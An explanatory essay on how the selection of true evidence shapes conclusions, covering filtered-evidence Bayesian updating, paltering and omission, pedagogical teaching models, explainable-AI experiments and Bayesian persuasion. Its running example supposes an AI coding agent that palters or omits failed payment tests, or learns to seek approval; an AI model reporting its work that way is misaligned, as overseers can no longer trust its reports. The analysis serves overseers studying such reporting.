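# How AI systems shape people's conclusions by choosing what to show them

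## Why the choice of what to show matters

AI systems that answer questions, summarise documents or carry out tasks show people only a small part of what they could show. A chatbot might give three reasons for an answer when it could have produced thirty, and a search assistant might condense twenty web pages into one paragraph. People draw conclusions from the part they see, so the selection can inform or mislead them, even when every statement in it is true. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and philosophers studied the same problem in human communication long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

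One example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. It usually checks its work with automatic tests, each of which runs a piece of the program and compares the result with the correct one. When the agent finishes, it tells the user which tests passed. The agent is the *sender*, the party that chooses what to show. The user is the *receiver*, the party that sees the selection and draws a conclusion from it. A user who is also responsible for judging, approving or correcting the agent's work, for example by deciding whether to release the new code to customers, is an *overseer* as well. The *selection rule* is how the sender picks what to show from everything it could show. One agent may report every result, another only the failures, and another whatever earlier users rewarded with a thumbs-up. The rule may not be written down, and the agent's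 developers may not know what it is.

The agent needs some rule for choosing what to show. A test run can print thousands of lines, and a user with time to read them all would have little use for a report. Pasting in the whole log doesn't help much, because the user will read only the top, so whoever set the order has chosen what the user sees. Picking results at random doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one of a thousand tests fails, the one that checks whether strangers can read customers' passwords. A good agent would always report that failure, but a report of two results picked at random would include it only about once in five hundred times.

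### What two passed tests are worth

Suppose a program is either good, meaning that it passes 90% of tests, or poor, meaning that it passes 50%. The user starts out thinking the two equally likely. That starting probability of 50% is the user's *prior*. Now the agent shows the user two passed tests. The probability the user gives to "good" afterwards is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes what it should be:

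P(good | evidence) = P(evidence | good) × P(good) / [P(evidence | good) × P(good) + P(evidence | poor) × P(poor)]

The vertical bar means "given". If the agent picked the two tests at random, a good program would pass both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a poor one with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The equal priors cancel, so the probability that a program that passed both is good is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or about 76%.

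The result changes if the agent ran ten tests and shows two passes whenever it has them. A good program almost always passes at least two of the ten, and a poor one fails to do so only about 1% of the time. The two likelihoods are now about 1 and 0.99, so the posterior stays at about 50% and the user learns almost nothing from the same two true statements.

The difference lies in what counts as evidence. The user observed the agent showing two passes, not the tests passing, so the formula should use the probability that the agent would show those two passes. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) build this into Bayes' rule in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. In their version, the listener's belief in a state of the world after hearing a message is proportional to the prior probability of that state multiplied by the probability that the speaker would choose that message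 if that state were true.

People also get the Monty Hall puzzle wrong by ignoring how the host chooses what to reveal. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides money, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains that whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule. If the host always opens a door and always picks an empty room, the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should keep door 1. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe the usual mistake as updating in a "naive space", one that leaves out the host's protocol. Updating this way gives the right answer under a condition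 called coarsening at random, which roughly means that the chance of revealing a piece of information is the same in every state that fits it. They show that this condition holds rather infrequently.

The choice of what to show can mislead people even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a die. Someone sees the roll and truthfully announces either "it's between 1 and 4" or "it's between 3 and 6". If the roll is a 3 or a 4, both statements are true, and the announcer picks one at random. A listener who hears "between 1 and 4" and takes it at face value will think the chance of a 3 or 4 is one in two. It is actually one in three, because a 1 or 2 always leads to that announcement, while a 3 or 4 leads to it only half the time.

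A receiver who knows the selection rule can correct for it, but one who assumes the wrong rule can be misled. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) illustrates this with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with even odds on which. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter would have named those three flips however they landed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the reporter names all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 0.06. A sender with more material to choose from can mislead more easily. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time still produces about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, and reporting only those could convince a trusting audience that it favours tails. As a partial remedy, Davis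 suggests that senders be open about the filter, because "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A coding agent could do this in one line, by writing that it ran ten tests and is listing two that passed.

### Three ways to read a selection

Most users of a coding agent don't know its rule for choosing what to show them, so they assume one, usually without noticing. A *literal receiver* takes the evidence at face value and ignores how the sender chose it. A *trusting learner* assumes that a helpful teacher chose the examples. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* (Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this assumption from the assumption that examples were sampled at random. A *sceptical receiver* assumes that the sender chose the evidence to win the argument, and asks why the sender showed nothing stronger.

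The two passes mean something different to each of them. In the table, the agent has run ten tests, and the prior is still 50%.

| Receiver | Assumed selection rule | Posterior that the program is good |
|---|---|---|
| Literal receiver | None; treats the two tests as a random pair | 76% |
| Trusting learner | The agent shows two passes if the program is good, and includes a failure, if it has one, when the program is poor | 99.9% |
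| Sceptical receiver | The agent shows every pass it has and hides the failures | Below 0.001% |
| Someone who knows the rule from the example above | The agent shows two passes whenever it has them | 50% |

The sceptic's figure follows from the assumption, absurd as it looks. An agent that shows every pass it has, and shows two, must have had eight failures. But if the agent was only being brief, the sceptic has rejected what may be a good program. In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns against this habit of dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody filtered it. The receiver still has to work out how much weight to give a true fact from a one-sided source.

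A user who is unsure which rule the agent follows can average over the possibilities, and Barnett and colleagues allow for a listener who does this. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that the agent either picked two tests at random or shows two passes whenever it can. Seeing two passes should then raise the user's probability that the program is good to about 59%. It should also raise the probability that the agent picked out the passes from 50% to about 65%, because an agent that does this shows two passes almost every time, while a random draw shows them only about half the time.

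### Lies, palters, omissions and abbreviations

None of the calculations so far depended on a false statement. Suppose the agent ran ten tests on a program, eight passed, and the two that failed both concern payments. The user asks whether the program works.

An agent that reported "All ten tests pass" would be lying, at least if it can be said to know that the statement is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it.

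"The login and search tests all pass" is true, but it encourages the user to assume that the rest passed too. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, study this tactic in negotiations between people and define *paltering* as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". In one of their examples, a negotiator expects a company's sales to be flat next year. When asked about next year, the negotiator truthfully replies that sales have grown consistently over the last ten years.

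Or the user might write "good, so payments work", and the agent might go on to the next task without a word. That is misleading by *omission*. As Rogers and colleagues point out, omission misleads only if the receiver already holds the wrong belief or fails to ask the relevant question. A palter can mislead without either condition. An overseer can therefore guard against omission by asking direct questions, but the agent can still answer a direct question with a palter.

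The lines between these categories are partly a matter of convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "lies of omission" are not lies under the traditional definition, because the speaker makes no statement. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), however, uses "lie by omission" for cases where a language model deliberately leaves out key information. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) counts some failures to correct a wrong impression as palters, while Rogers and colleagues would classify them as omissions.

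Schauer and Zeckhauser make a good argument for worrying about palters, statements that are true but misleading, at least as much as about lies. In their analysis, a lie combines an intent to deceive, literally false words and a listener who ends up with a false belief. A successful palter lacks only the false words. One of the two, a tournament bridge player, admits that he might say he and his partner reached the finals of a recent world championship without adding that a tenth of the pairs do, or mentioning his more frequent worse results. There may be only one way to lie about a given matter but many ways to palter about it. Palters are also harder to detect and easier to deny, since the speaker can always claim that the listener misunderstood. Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies, though they concede that a tally would be difficult. An overseer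 who checks each sentence of the agent's report against the test log will catch the false claim "all ten tests pass" but will miss the palter "the login and search tests all pass".

These definitions all mention intent, which makes them hard to apply to AI. Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and that the selective use of facts may not be clearly either rational persuasion or manipulation. For AI, it is simplest to define paltering as misleading someone with true statements, and to treat the cause separately. The system may have followed an instruction, or it may have learned to do it in training because people liked reports that sounded good.

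That leaves *harmless abbreviation*. "Eight of ten tests pass; the two payment tests fail" harmlessly leaves out almost everything in the log. A reasonable test is whether the receiver would reach a different conclusion after seeing the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related argument that keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving them, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. The user who reads the short report doesn't know how many milliseconds each test took, but holds no false belief about it. Whether an omission is harmless depends on what the user wants to know, so leaving out a forty-second delay would not be harmless if the user was worried about speed.

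Literal accuracy is a poor guide here too. "The tests took a minute" is false if they took 52 seconds, but it tells most users all they need to know. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic study of senders who dislike both lying and deceiving, argues more generally that strict penalties for literal untruths may punish statements that convey what matters better than a literal description would.

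### Four questions to ask

Three questions help in judging any case of this kind. The first is who chose what to show. The agent wrote the message, but its developers trained it, and the company that deployed it may have told it to keep reports short and cheerful. The second is what else the sender could have shown. Two passes out of two look the same as two out of ten when only the passes are shown. The third is what the receiver assumed about the choice. In the table above, changing that assumption alone moved the answer from almost nothing to near certainty.

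The last question is whether the receiver's beliefs moved toward the truth, and one report isn't enough to answer it. Suppose an agent reports on a hundred programs, half of them good, and shows two passes whenever it has them. For almost every program, a literal receiver ends up 76% sure that it is good. This moves the receiver toward the truth on the fifty good programs and equally far away from it on nearly all of the fifty poor ones. Anyone who checked only the good programs would conclude that the reports were working well.

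## A teacher choosing examples

Learners are often right to expect a helpful teacher. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) describes someone teaching the word "dog" by showing several kinds of dog, not just dalmatians, so that the student doesn't take the word to mean "dalmatian". This works only because the teacher thinks about what the student will conclude, and the student can assume that a teacher who meant "dalmatian" would have shown only dalmatians.

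*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) gives a mathematical model of how a teacher chooses examples. The model explains why a few well-chosen examples can teach a learner so much, and why trusting the teacher can mislead the learner when the teacher leaves something out.

### Two equations that depend on each other

The teacher in the model knows the right answer and picks the examples. The learner sees them and knows that the teacher is trying to help. Each has an equation:

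P_teacher(d | h) ∝ [P_learner(h | d)]^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ_h′ [P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)]

Here *h* is a hypothesis, one of the possible answers, and *d* is the data, meaning the example or examples shown. P_learner(h | d) is the probability the learner gives *h* after seeing *d*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the teacher's probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to one.

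In the teacher's equation, the more strongly an example would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, the more often the teacher picks it. The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favors better examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the hypothesis, and when α is very large, the teacher always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so an example that would leave the learner twice as sure of the right answer is twice as likely to be chosen.

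The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's selection rule as the likelihood. P(h) is the prior, and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ the learner is considering.

The two equations are circular, since the teacher needs to know what the learner will conclude and the learner needs to know what the teacher would choose. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks the examples are random, work out how a teacher would choose for that learner, then work out what a learner who expected those choices would conclude, and so on until the numbers stop changing. The starting point matters because the equations usually have more than one solution. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices and conclusions resemble the result, not that anybody goes through these rounds in their head.

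### One flagged dog

Suppose an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, flags either dogs only or all animals. The user doesn't know which and considers them equally likely. The sender can show the user one flagged picture, of either a dog or a cat, and chooses the dog.

A literal receiver notices that the classifier would flag the dog in either case, so it keeps its estimate at 1/2. A flagged cat would have ruled out a dogs-only classifier, which never flags cats.

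Now suppose the user trusts the sender to be a helpful teacher. If the classifier flags only dogs, the teacher must show a dog. If it flags all animals, the teacher can show a dog, which would lead a literal receiver to give the right answer a probability of 1/2, or a cat, which would raise that probability to 1. The teacher chooses between them in proportion to those probabilities, and so shows the dog one time in three. A user who sees a dog therefore gives "dogs only" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

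The teacher can also plan for a user who reasons this way. After seeing the dog, this user gives "all animals" a probability of only 1/4, so a teacher of "all animals" shows the dog one time in five. A user who expects this and sees the dog gives the alternative a probability of 5/6.

| Rounds of reasoning about the teacher | Chance that a teacher of "all animals" shows a dog | User's probability for "dogs only" after seeing a dog |
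|---|---|---|
| None (literal receiver) | Not considered | 1/2 |
| One | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Two | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| Three | 1/7 | 7/8 |

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with the same structure as the dogs case. The paper calls this back-and-forth between a teacher's choices and a learner's conclusions *cooperative inference*, and measures its success by the average probability that the learner gives to the concept the teacher had in mind. In the dogs case, a teacher who plans for a learner who takes the examples literally gets an average of 2/3. If both sides keep reasoning about each other, the average approaches 1.

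Mutual reasoning between teacher and learner doesn't always succeed. Yang and colleagues prove a condition for perfect teaching when there are as many possible examples as hypotheses and the learner starts with no preference among the hypotheses. There must be exactly one way to match each hypothesis with a different example that fits it. The dogs case meets this condition because the cat fits only "all animals", which leaves the dog for "dogs only". If the choice were between "all mammals" and "all animals", a dog and a cat would each fit both, so mutual reasoning wouldn't help. The teacher would need an example that fits only "all animals", such as a picture of a lizard.

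The result also depends on what the user thinks the sender could have shown. Suppose the sender could also show pictures that the classifier did not flag. A teacher trying to convey "dogs only" would then have a better example, an unflagged cat, and would use it two times in three. A helpful teacher would be equally unlikely to show the flagged dog under either hypothesis, so even a trusting user who saw it should stay at 1/2.

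### What happens when the sender leaves out the cats

So far, the sender really has been a helpful teacher. Suppose instead that the classifier flags all animals, but the sender shows a dog. Perhaps the sender had only dog pictures available, or picked the sharpest photograph.

The trusting user moves further from the truth by reasoning more about the sender, even though the picture is genuine and the classifier flagged it. The literal receiver gives the truth a probability of 1/2, while the trusting user gives it 1/4 after one round of reasoning and 1/6 after two.

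Showing more true evidence makes this worse. If the sender shows three flagged pictures, each of which could have been a dog or a cat, there are eight possible sequences, and the seven that contain a cat would reveal the answer. A helpful teacher of "all animals" would almost always use one of those seven. After seeing three dogs, a trusting user who does one round of reasoning therefore gives the truth a probability of only 1/16, while the literal receiver still gives it 1/2.

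If the sender shows dogs whatever the classifier does, the right answer is 1/2. The literal receiver reaches it only by luck, without considering the sender at all. With a good teacher, ignoring the sender would make it miss most of what the examples could teach it.

### Do people reason this way?

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a "rectangle game". A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help a learner work out where it is. The computer shows whether each point is inside or outside. According to the model, two points inside the rectangle should go in opposite corners, because a learner who expects this will draw the tightest rectangle around them. A point outside should go just beyond the edge, to rule out larger rectangles.

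Seventy-three undergraduates took part, 18 of them as teachers first and learners afterwards. The teachers chose points much as the model predicted. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were close to the boundary. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

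One result didn't fit. When learners saw one point inside and one outside, only those who had already played the teacher put the inside point near a corner. The others tended to do the opposite. People may need practice choosing examples before they can infer much from someone else's choice.

The rectangle game is also a flawed test of trust, because the comparison group chose its own points and so saw different evidence. A second experiment by Shafto and colleagues avoids this. They gave 28 students a set of 27 "widgets", cards with lines of various lengths, and asked them to pick three that would teach someone what widgets look like. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line. Then 84 other people each saw three widgets and rated how likely further cards, with shorter and longer lines, were to be widgets too. Some saw sets that the students had picked and others saw random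 sets. Separately, the researchers told half of the 84 people that a teacher had chosen the cards and the other half that the cards were a random sample.

People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards drew narrower conclusions from the same kinds of cards. The narrowest conclusions came from those who believed this about cards that were actually random. The model predicts this, because a teacher would have included a long line and a short one to mark the limits, whereas random cards tend to bunch in the middle. Like the user with the flagged dog, these people inferred something from a choice that nobody had made.

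### Children and the toy with four functions

In the widget experiment, misplaced trust changed some ratings. It can also stop people from looking for the missing information themselves. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, by Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, showed this with preschoolers in a science museum. The researchers built a toy out of plastic pipes with four hidden functions: it could squeak, light up, play notes and show a child's face in a mirror.

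The experimenter told 25 of the 85 children, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and made it squeak. Another group saw the same demonstration, but the experimenter then interrupted herself, saying she had forgotten to do something. In a third group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

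The children who had a proper lesson found an average of 0.72 of the three remaining functions, while the other groups averaged between 1.15 and 1.3. The taught children also tried fewer kinds of action and spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident.

The model explains this the same way it explains the missing cat. If the toy did four things, a helpful teacher who knew this would have demonstrated all four, so a teacher who stops at one implies that there is only one. An interruption or an accident cancels the inference, because the adult may have had more to show or may not have known what else the toy did.

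In a second experiment, with 64 children, those who watched the adult teach another child about the squeak explored about as little as those who had the lesson themselves. They found an average of 0.75 other functions, compared with 0.50 for the children who were taught directly. Those who watched the adult teach their parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues think the children expected another child to need the same lesson as they did and an adult to need a different one. They concede that the children may have paid less attention to their parents.

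They call the children's behaviour rational but are less sure that it is desirable. The children would lose very little by not exploring if their teacher knew everything about the toy and had time to show it. But the experimenter in the museum knew about the other three functions and deliberately did not show them.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, argue that teaching does not by itself limit how much children explore. They gave 148 preschoolers in Hungary a new toy that also had four functions. For some, an adult demonstrated one function and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" Others played until they found a function on their own, and the adult then took the toy away and said the same thing. Two more groups saw a demonstration or made a discovery but did not hear the remark, and 20 children just played.

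After the remark, children spent a little over half of their time on the function, whether the adult had demonstrated it or they had found it themselves. But their play was clearly narrower only when the adult had demonstrated it. Those children tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with 5.8 for the children who had found it themselves and about 6 in the two groups without the remark.

The evidence is a little less clear than the title suggests. The four groups didn't differ enough in how many other functions the children found to pass the test Zsoldos and Király had set, though the demonstration group did find fewer than the children who just played. When they pooled the groups, children who heard the instructive remark tried fewer kinds of action overall. Still, their main result agrees with the model. An adult who comments on what a child has found didn't choose it, so the child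 has no reason to take the adult's silence about other functions as a sign that there are none.

Children can also notice when a teacher leaves things out. MIT News' *The whole truth* covered research on these "sins of omission" by Hyowon Gweon, who had worked on the museum study, and her colleagues. Six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach somebody one function of a toy. They rated the puppet lower when the toy had three other functions than when it had only that one, although the demonstration was identical. Six-year-olds who had seen a teacher leave out functions also explored that teacher's next toy more broadly. Four-year-olds rated the teacher lower only if they had first seen another teacher give a complete lesson.

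So even young children withdraw trust from someone who has misled them. But the children had to know about the omitted functions to object. In the museum, a child who believed the toy only squeaked had little reason to press the other parts and find out otherwise.

### Teaching people what a classifier will do

The same mathematics can be used to choose explanations of AI systems. A user often has to guess how a classifier will label a picture, for example when deciding which of its answers to check. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested a method that picks pictures to help users make these guesses, in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*.

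*Bayesian Teaching* essentially implements the teacher's equation in software. It needs a target conclusion for the user to reach, a stock of possible explanations, and a simulated user to stand in for P_learner. The software tries explanations on the simulated user and favours those that make the target conclusion most probable. It does only one round, so the simulated user interprets the examples without considering why they were chosen.

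The classifier in this experiment was a version of ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories such as "barn" and "flagpole". Yang and colleagues also used a modified ResNet-50 as the simulated user. For each photograph, they looked for four training pictures, two from each of two categories, that would lead the simulated user to the same answer as the classifier. They counted a set as helpful if the probability of a match was above 0.8.

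The 631 participants, recruited online, each saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two categories an image classifier, called "the robot", would choose. They got no feedback on their guesses. The classifier was wrong about 100 of the photographs. Some participants saw only the photograph and the category names. Others also saw example pictures, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier), or both.

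| Correct guesses about the robot | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and saliency maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the robot was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the robot saw what they saw, which Yang and colleagues call *belief projection*. Someone who recognised every photograph and expected the robot to do the same would predict its answers with 100% accuracy when it was right, 0% when it was wrong and 33% overall. The projection was strongest for familiar categories, where people found the answer easy and so didn't expect the robot to miss it.

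The explanations weakened this habit, but the gain is smaller than it looks from the overall figures. Even with the full explanation, people did worse than a coin toss at predicting the robot's mistakes, and they became more suspicious of its correct answers. The overall score rose because the robot got two thirds of the photographs wrong, an error rate that would be far too high in actual use. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right nine times out of ten, the explanations would lower the overall score from about 80% to about 75%. They would raise it only if the classifier was wrong more than about 36% of the time. People might respond differently to a better robot, though, and an overseer might accept some false alarms in return for catching more errors.

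The examples and the saliency maps also had different effects. The maps helped people predict the robot's mistakes, perhaps because they showed it attending to irrelevant parts of the picture, but made people worse at predicting its correct answers. The examples were the part of the explanation closest to Shafto's model, in which a teacher picks whole examples. Compared with a random mix, helpful examples made people better at predicting the robot when it was right but had no clear effect when it was wrong. They were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier.

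### Knowing the learner and choosing the lesson

One likely reason is that the simulated user was too much like the robot. It was closely related to the classifier, and where the classifier confuses a barn with a flagpole, the simulated user may be easy to lead into the same mistake, while a person looking at a barn is not. When the robot was wrong, Yang and colleagues could learn nothing from the simulated user's response to the examples about how well people would predict the robot.

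The method depends on a good model of the learner. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a poor one produces unreliable and confusing explanations. They suggest building separate models for different users, such as engineers and doctors, and testing each model on bad explanations as well as good ones to see whether it can predict when people will make mistakes. They also advise against always choosing the explanation with the highest score. If the model of the user is slightly wrong, the supposed best example may fail every time, whereas varying the examples will do better on average.

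Milli and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks, a teacher to choose examples and a student to learn from them. When the networks trained together, they could develop a private code, in which a picture of a giraffe could mean "dog". In the researchers' version of the rectangle game, the student could work out the rectangle from two points that bore no obvious relation to it. Milli and colleagues then trained the student on random examples first, kept it fixed, and trained the teacher to suit it. This time the teacher learned to give opposite corners, as people do. A high score with one learner therefore doesn't show that the examples would mean anything to another.

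The dogs example has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the classifier flags only dogs, and the sender expects a trusting user who will reason for two rounds. The sender shows a flagged dog and expects the user to reach 5/6. If the user is instead a literal receiver, they learn nothing from the example. An unflagged cat would be a safer choice if the sender can show one, because it settles the question for both kinds of user without relying on trust.

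The teacher's equation takes *h* as given, so even a perfect model of the learner doesn't determine what the sender should teach. Shafto and colleagues assume that *h* is true, but the calculation works just as well for a falsehood. Suppose a classifier flags all animals, but the sender wants the user to believe it flags only dogs. The sender can put "dogs only" in place of *h* and will get the answer "show a dog". Requiring genuine examples doesn't prevent this, because the classifier really does flag the dog.

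The choice of target can also go wrong without bad intent. Yang and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know why a classifier diagnosed cancer in one patient, and a chief radiologist who wants to know which scans the classifier can handle alone. The doctor needs examples close to that patient's scan, while the radiologist needs to see the regions where the classifier tends to make mistakes. Even a perfect set of examples for the doctor might leave those regions out.

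They also distinguish between auditing an AI system and working with one. An auditor already knows the right answers and wants to predict the system's behaviour, so the system's own decision is a sensible target for the examples. The people guessing about the robot were in this position. For the 100 photographs that the robot got wrong, the "helpful" examples were those that led the simulated user to the wrong category. Someone relying on the robot to identify what was in the photograph would have seen four genuine pictures, chosen for how well they supported a mistake. Yang and colleagues say the target for such users should also include the truth, but then somebody has to supply the right answer before the software can choose examples to teach it.

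## A prosecutor choosing an investigation

Unlike a helpful teacher, who picks examples so that the learner will reach the right answer, many senders care only about what the receiver does. A seller wants the customer to buy, and a coding agent trained on users' approval may have learned to seek approval. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that such a sender can gain a great deal by deciding in advance what the receiver will be able to find out, even when the evidence is true and the receiver knows the sender's aim and reasons perfectly. Economists call the theory that grew out of the paper *Bayesian persuasion*.

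### Thirty guilty defendants, sixty convictions

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad. The judge therefore convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and would acquit without further evidence.

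Before the trial, the prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to call as a witness, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the experts. The law requires the prosecutor to report the result truthfully, whatever it is. The prosecutor controls only the design, which determines how often the investigation will point to guilt when the defendant is guilty and how often it will do so when the defendant is innocent.

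An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation does twice as well. It reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that makes 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people. The judge hears "guilty" 60 times, and by Bayes' rule should conclude:

P(guilty | report of "guilty") = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5

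This is just enough to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, so the judge acquits them. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. If the investigation reported "guilty" for one more innocent person, only 30 of the 61 "guilty" reports would be right, and the judge would acquit everybody. When the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, the judge has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge then convicts. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's payoff usually doesn't depend on such an assumption. Here the prosecutor could have the investigation report "guilty" for 29 innocent people instead of 30 and be sure of 59 convictions.

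The investigation does not make the judge right more often. With it, the judge is right about 70 defendants, convicting the 30 guilty ones and acquitting 40 innocent ones. A judge who heard no evidence and acquitted everyone would also be right about 70, but the 30 mistakes would be guilty people going free instead of innocent people going to prison.

The investigation still makes the judge's beliefs more accurate. The average gap between the judge's probability of guilt and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent) falls from 0.42 to 0.30. The prosecutor has given the judge real information, but it doesn't help the judge decide better. Similarly, an overseer could receive a test report that is accurate and informative but doesn't help with the decision at hand.

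### The average that no sender can change

In the example, the judge's probability of guilt ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The average must equal the prior for any receiver who reasons correctly. If the judge expected, on average, to be more convinced of guilt after the investigation, the judge should already be more convinced.

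Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the sender. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation will produce it. In that investigation, the probability of a report in a given state is the probability of that state after the report, times the overall probability of the report, divided by the state's prior. For an innocent defendant and a report of "guilty", this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

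The sender therefore wants to spread the receiver's beliefs around the prior in the way that gives the sender the highest expected payoff. A graph can show this, with the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis, counting a conviction as 1. The payoff is 0 for probabilities below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph would rise in a straight line from 0 at the left edge to 1 at a probability of 0.5, then run flat. The string traces the *concave closure* of the payoff, which is the lowest curve that never bends upward and never dips below the graph.

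The string's height at the prior is the best the sender can do. A point on a straight stretch of the string is a mixture of the two points at its ends, and an investigation can mix beliefs in the same way. At 0.3, the string's height is 0.6, so the prosecutor can win at most 60% of the time. The best investigation leaves the judge with one of the two beliefs at the ends of that stretch, certain innocence or a 50% chance of guilt. If the prior were 0.5 or more, the string would lie on the graph and the prosecutor would have no reason to investigate.

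If the whole payoff curve bends upward, full disclosure is best for the sender. For example, if the payoff is the square of the receiver's belief, which starts at 0.3, silence gives 0.09, while full disclosure gives 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.3. If the whole curve bends downward, silence is best. With a payoff equal to the square root of the belief, silence gives about 0.55 and full disclosure still gives 0.3. The prosecutor's payoff is a step, which doesn't bend the same way throughout, so a partly informative investigation is best.

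Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the policy that is best for society and a fixed extreme one. The lobbyist should pay for a study that reveals everything if the best policy has more than half the weight, and for no study if it has less than half. This doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed policy is. A slanted study is never the best choice here, although industries often seem to fund them. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where slanted studies do benefit lobbyists, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be able to distort the results, or their payoffs may differ from those in the example.

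Their theory also predicts that, under the prosecutor's best strategy, the judge acquits only when certain the defendant is innocent and convicts on evidence that is just sufficient. A car dealer who follows the same strategy will tell some customers that a car isn't for them. This makes the dealer more credible to the rest, who end up just convinced enough to buy.

### What a stricter overseer gains

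Suppose an overseer approves a program if the probability that it is good is at least *t*, and the prior probability *p* is below *t*. Among the approved programs, the share of good ones must be at least *t*. Only a fraction *p* of all programs are good, so the sender can't get approval for more than *p*/*t* of all programs. A test like the prosecutor's reaches this limit by passing every good program and just enough poor ones to bring the share of good programs among those that pass down to *t*.

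| Approval threshold | Approved, out of 100 programs | Poor programs among them | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 3 | 97 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The table uses a prior of 0.3 throughout. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts approvals from 60% to 33%, but every good program is still approved because the sender responds with a more informative test. The overseer's choice of threshold therefore determines how much the overseer learns.

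This works only if the sender knows the threshold before designing the test and believes the overseer will keep to it. If the sender designs for 0.5 and the overseer then demands 0.9, no program will pass. But an overseer who minds both mistakes equally will be tempted to approve a program that is 80% likely to be good, and a sender who expects this will go back to the weaker test. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver could force full disclosure by committing to the sender's least favourite action whenever any doubt remained.

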